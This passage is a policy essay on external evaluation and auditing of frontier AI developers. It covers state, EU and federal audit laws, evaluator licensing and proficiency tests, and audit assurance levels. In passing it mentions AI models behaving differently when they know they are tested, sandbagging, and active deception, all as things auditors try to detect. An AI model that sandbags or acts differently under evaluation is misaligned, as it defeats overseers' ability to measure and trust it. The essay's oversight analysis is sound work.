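Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three say they never received a written explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about information while doing a job that involves talking to evaluators. The information in dispute was both a trade secret and a safety matter. Balesni had been campaigning against designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning, and it is hard to discuss those designs without revealing how the models are built. Anthropic's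 agreement with METR also puts model architecture off limits.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make later evaluations less informative. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired has good reason to avoid all such conversations. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. These would also let OpenAI show which rule an employee had broken.

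### Alternatives to the developer's veto

A full confidential report to a regulator would solve part of the problem. The regulator could read the attack details and trade secrets that the public can't, and it could ask why the public version left something out. But confidential evidence helps only if someone acts on it. In Gujarat, accurate audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator punished the worst plants. A regulator could also keep an embarrassing report quiet, particularly if its minister had praised the developer.

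Employees need a similar route. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they accepted that once this route existed, staff should use it instead of going public with confidential information. An engineer who saw staff ignore an alarm could then report it to someone other than an evaluator who needs the company's attestation.

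Another option is to publish a summary and keep the full evidence in a sealed annex that only approved people can read. Someone other than the developer should decide what goes into the annex. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests an independent reviewer with security expertise, and says the public version should record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. The British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee offers a partial model. The prime minister can remove secret material from its reports to Parliament, but each report must include a statement of whether anything has been removed.

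A sealed annex to METR's Anthropic report would have let a few qualified outsiders check the evidence behind its estimates without revealing useful details to rivals. Such an annex should have a set date for unsealing, since many trade secrets in AI lose their value within a year or two. The main difficulty is finding reviewers who understand the material and have no stake in it, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A vague public summary could also allow bad results to stay hidden in the annex.

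Neither option helps if nobody knows that a test took place. Medicine had this problem with drug trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published studies of 12 antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's own files on 74 trials. The agency had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in print and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Turner's team could find the missing trials only because the agency had recorded them before anyone knew the results.

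AI evaluators could create a similar record by registering each planned test with an outside body. The entry would give the claim being tested, the model, the method in general terms, the evaluator and the due date for results. The evaluator would later add the result or explain why there isn't one. If a developer had commissioned five jailbreak tests and published two, everyone could see that three were missing. Registering the main measure in advance would also make it harder to switch later to one that makes the model look better.

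Registration suits fixed tests better than red teaming, because red teamers can't list in advance the attacks they will invent. They could still register their target, budget and end date. A detailed entry might let the developer train against the test, so the evaluator should keep the tasks private until the test is finished. Developers could also flood the register with vague plans, or run tests privately first and register only the ones they expect to pass. Even so, registration would take little time or money and would reveal no secrets, and developers and evaluators could start without waiting for a new law. Apollo has already done something similar by announcing four claims and two reports before starting work, so people will notice if the second report never appears.

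## What the law requires and who checks the evaluators

In December 2026, a developer can still legally release its most powerful model in the United States without any outside testing. In the European Union, a developer that has signed the official code of practice needs a reason to skip outside testing. The regimes below would change this to very different degrees.

| Regime and status | Who must be tested | By whom | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
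|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Models trained with over 10^25 computing operations | The developer; under the Code, also outside evaluators, with exceptions | Before release, with reports updated at least every six months for the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
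| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with over 10^26 operations by developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | With each new or substantially changed model | The public, in summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer | Much the same as in California | The public, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million |
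| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Much the same as in California | An auditor the developer hires | Every year | The public and the state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed verifier and a separate auditor | Every six months for the verifier, every year for the auditor | The public, in transparency reports; the Commerce Department, for catastrophic risks | $1 million per violation per day |

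For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum penalty is $600 million. In Illinois, the same company would pay at most $1 million for skipping its first audit, which may be less than the audit would cost.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above the computing threshold carries this risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it does not require an outsider to do any of this.

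The Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. A developer may also skip it after searching early and finding no qualified evaluators, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

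Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer makes the initial judgement about each. If a company concludes from its own tests that a new model is as safe as the last one, no one else has to check those tests unless the AI Office objects. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing by independent evaluators, which is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

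Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those don't show whether the developer complies, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request access to the model and its source code for these tests. If it finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The three state laws give officials no comparable power to act on a bad test result.

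Article 15 of the Act also explicitly requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be robust, meaning they must withstand errors and attempts at manipulation. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties, and it must follow that framework. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and how far third parties were involved. A developer that involved no third parties could apparently comply by disclosing that.

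In these laws, "catastrophic" roughly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A shop's AI assistant leaking addresses falls far short of this threshold, as did the attack on Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

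New York's RAISE Act follows the same template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and enforcement mechanisms in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed this framework as a de facto national standard.

### Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first law in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's safety requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

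The act does not require the auditor to attack a model. The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against, so a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a consultancy such as Accenture, which has a large joint business with Anthropic.

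The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of public documents, but may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and must explain them as far as it safely can.

Under the act, state officials who ask for the report also get access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have one sometimes. But the act gives them no clear right to an unredacted report, which undermines one of the main benefits of reporting to a regulator.

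The act also protects certain employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not include outside evaluators among those recipients, so an engineer who told an embedded evaluator about an ignored alarm would have no obvious protection under the act.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would require a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether a very large developer's framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor to certify each year that the company followed it. This would close the main gap in the Illinois law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would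 need an IVO. Developers in a middle tier, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need only the yearly audit.

The Commerce Department would license the IVOs but could intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Much of the responsibility would fall to one new official, an under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes this post in a single line of its definitions.

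LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. A federal law could also replace the state ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the June draft by two of the same sponsors could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

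The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not in the table because it creates no legal duty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it endorses self-regulation and so risks devaluing independent verification. The accord may still have done some good, since OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling it.

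### Licensing evaluators

California has begun to regulate evaluators without requiring any developer to use them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The criteria must cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. An IVO may still take payment at market rates from the company it assesses.

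The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bans unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. Official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the limits on auditors working for companies they audit became much weaker between the earlier drafts and the enacted version. The earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the enacted law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

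A licence shows that an evaluator met the entry conditions. It doesn't show that the evaluator finds flaws.

### Testing the testers

The most direct check is a proficiency test, in which an accreditor gives an evaluator models with flaws the accreditor knows about. Forensic laboratories take similar tests, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets rules for the organisations that run the tests. Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI evaluators.

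Suppose an accreditor supplies 20 models, ten with a planted flaw and ten without. The evaluator finds eight of the flaws and wrongly flags one sound model. If those rates held in real work, a clean report would be worth having. A buyer who thought a product had a 30% chance of a serious flaw could lower that to about 9% after a clean report:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

Another evaluator might hold the same licence and have the same rate of false alarms but find only three of the ten flaws. The buyer could then lower the estimate only to 25%.

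Ten planted flaws are too few for a precise score, because an evaluator who finds eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. And evaluators may try harder when they know they are being tested, just as models may behave differently when they know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases into routine work where possible. For a confidential model this would need the developer's help, but an accreditor could start with altered copies of open-weight models.

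A skilled evaluator can still use a method that doesn't support the conclusion, such as replaying old attacks to test resistance to new ones. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want research bodies to test the evaluation methods, just as nuclear regulators compare computer models of reactors with experimental data. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists.

An oversight body would then review a random sample of finished evaluations, along with high-stakes cases and any that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its licence. Kalkar and colleagues insist that this body should not conduct evaluations itself. The June draft in Congress did not meet that standard, because it would have made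 CAISI, which tests models, the main licensing body for other testers.

Repeating an evaluation costs more than reviewing the paperwork, but it can catch badly run tests that a tidy report hides. Neither the Illinois act nor SB 813 provides for unannounced repeats like those in Gujarat.

Peer review is cheaper but weaker. American accounting firms used to review one another, and in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte found that the quality controls at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, were sound. Later that year, Congress created a separate body to inspect auditors. AI evaluators would face a similar difficulty in reviewing one another, because the field is small and many of its members know each other. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen and others that warns of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about risk.

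Lawsuits can also discipline evaluators, as they seem to have done for American financial auditors. The June draft would have given IVOs immunity except for wilful misconduct. The case for immunity is that a nonprofit with 50 staff can't survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar accident, and might refuse the work. But immunity this broad would also protect careless evaluators, so a cap on damages with compulsory insurance would be better.

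In California, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit does not settle whether the developer is liable. This seems right, because a developer that could escape liability with a clean report would have even more reason to seek a lenient evaluator.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues have a more ambitious plan, in which auditors would examine an AI company as a whole, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

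An audit can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. Auditors may test the flagship product while staff use a riskier internal model. They may test a filter that the company later loosens, or approve two components that are safe on their own but dangerous when combined. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

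Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Even with deep access, an evaluator who looks at one system for a week could reach only a low level.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions and with filters on or off, plus some internal information | Yes |
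| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's practices, with partial access to internals, logs and staff in several teams | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, with authority to pursue any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet |

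AAL-1 would be the baseline for frontier developers, and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging, and compare statistical signatures of the audited and public models to confirm that the two models are the same.

OpenAI's November pilots only partly reach AAL-2 because each has a narrow agreed scope. Under the Illinois law, auditors will review company practices, as AAL-2 requires, but they don't have to test any systems.

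The levels make audits easier to compare and make clear what auditors can't yet do. Brundage and colleagues accept that the two lower levels are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes. Some of the plan's many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from demand for them, though that work is also why they know what is feasible.

### Evaluating each use

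Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so their November 2026 proposal ties each finding to a particular use. If a company used one model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, only the screening might need an IVO. The finding would cover a stated version of the model, purpose and group of users, and would not apply to another customer.

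Before starting, the IVO would record its plan and the evidence it needed. If the company refused a request, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority could make a binding decision. An IVO that still lacked evidence could report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, so that a company wouldn't pass by withholding records.

Organisations that merely use AI often don't hold those records. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system and couldn't give the state's auditor a complete and credible set in time. A hospital that rents an AI assistant could easily be in the same position, so developers would have to share relevant information with the IVO that evaluates the hospital's system.

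The plan's weakness is that it needs so many institutions. Besides the IVOs, it requires an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, a certification body, a standards body and research institutions to validate methods. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the auditor register alone at $5 million to $10 million a year. Kalkar and colleagues accept that much of this doesn't exist yet and suggest building it in stages.

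The two proposals would work well together. The hospital could use an audit of the developer to decide whether to believe the developer's claims about the model, but it would need an evaluation of its own system to find out whether the assistant omits allergies.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Some critics fear that the law will lock in evaluation methods before anyone knows whether they work. Supporters concede that the science is young, and a member of Fathom, which developed the IVO model, admits in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". If a law had made METR's 2025 task suite compulsory, companies would now have to run a test that has become too easy for the best models.

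The American laws mostly avoid this. Illinois refers to generally accepted standards and best practices, and California's agency must revise its criteria regularly. But auditors may then have few firm standards to apply. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating what evaluators can already verify from what they can't yet measure reliably, and phasing in duties as methods improve. For example, an auditor can already establish whether a promised test took place, but can't yet rate the severity of a jailbreak on an agreed scale.

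Better evidence supports the fear that licensed evaluators will compete to be lenient, since Gujarat's certified auditors reported what their clients wanted. Illinois and California both let the assessed company choose and pay its evaluator. The threat of losing a licence helps only if someone notices the leniency. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* lists misrepresentation and loss of independence as grounds for revoking a licence under the FRONTIER Act, but an evaluator could repeatedly miss flaws without misrepresenting anything or losing its independence.

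Publishing evaluators' proficiency scores would expose the weak ones, but it would also show developers which evaluator finds the fewest flaws. Regulators should therefore also set a minimum passing score and, preferably, assign evaluators to developers themselves.

Compliance costs are a smaller problem than they first appear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". If an audit costs $2 million, that is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 0.4% for one just above Illinois's threshold. The burden is heavier for the smaller company, but most start-ups are exempt. The same audit could cost 4% of revenue in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, but only for companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Overlapping rules could add to the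 cost, so Illinois lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law if the state approves that law.

Small evaluators may have more reason to complain than small developers. AB 1405 charges auditors a yearly fee and exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules. These terms may favour large accounting firms over a three-person red team that is better at breaking models.

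Audits may also create false confidence. A customer who reads that an auditor found a company compliant may conclude that its model is safe, when the auditor checked only that the company kept its promises. Stating the assurance level and the limits of the audit would help careful readers, but a sales team has little reason to repeat them.

The Illinois act offers some protection by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would risk a penalty if it advertised its compliance audit as proof that nobody could use its model to help build a weapon. The act would not cover a claim that the audit proved the model could not leak addresses.
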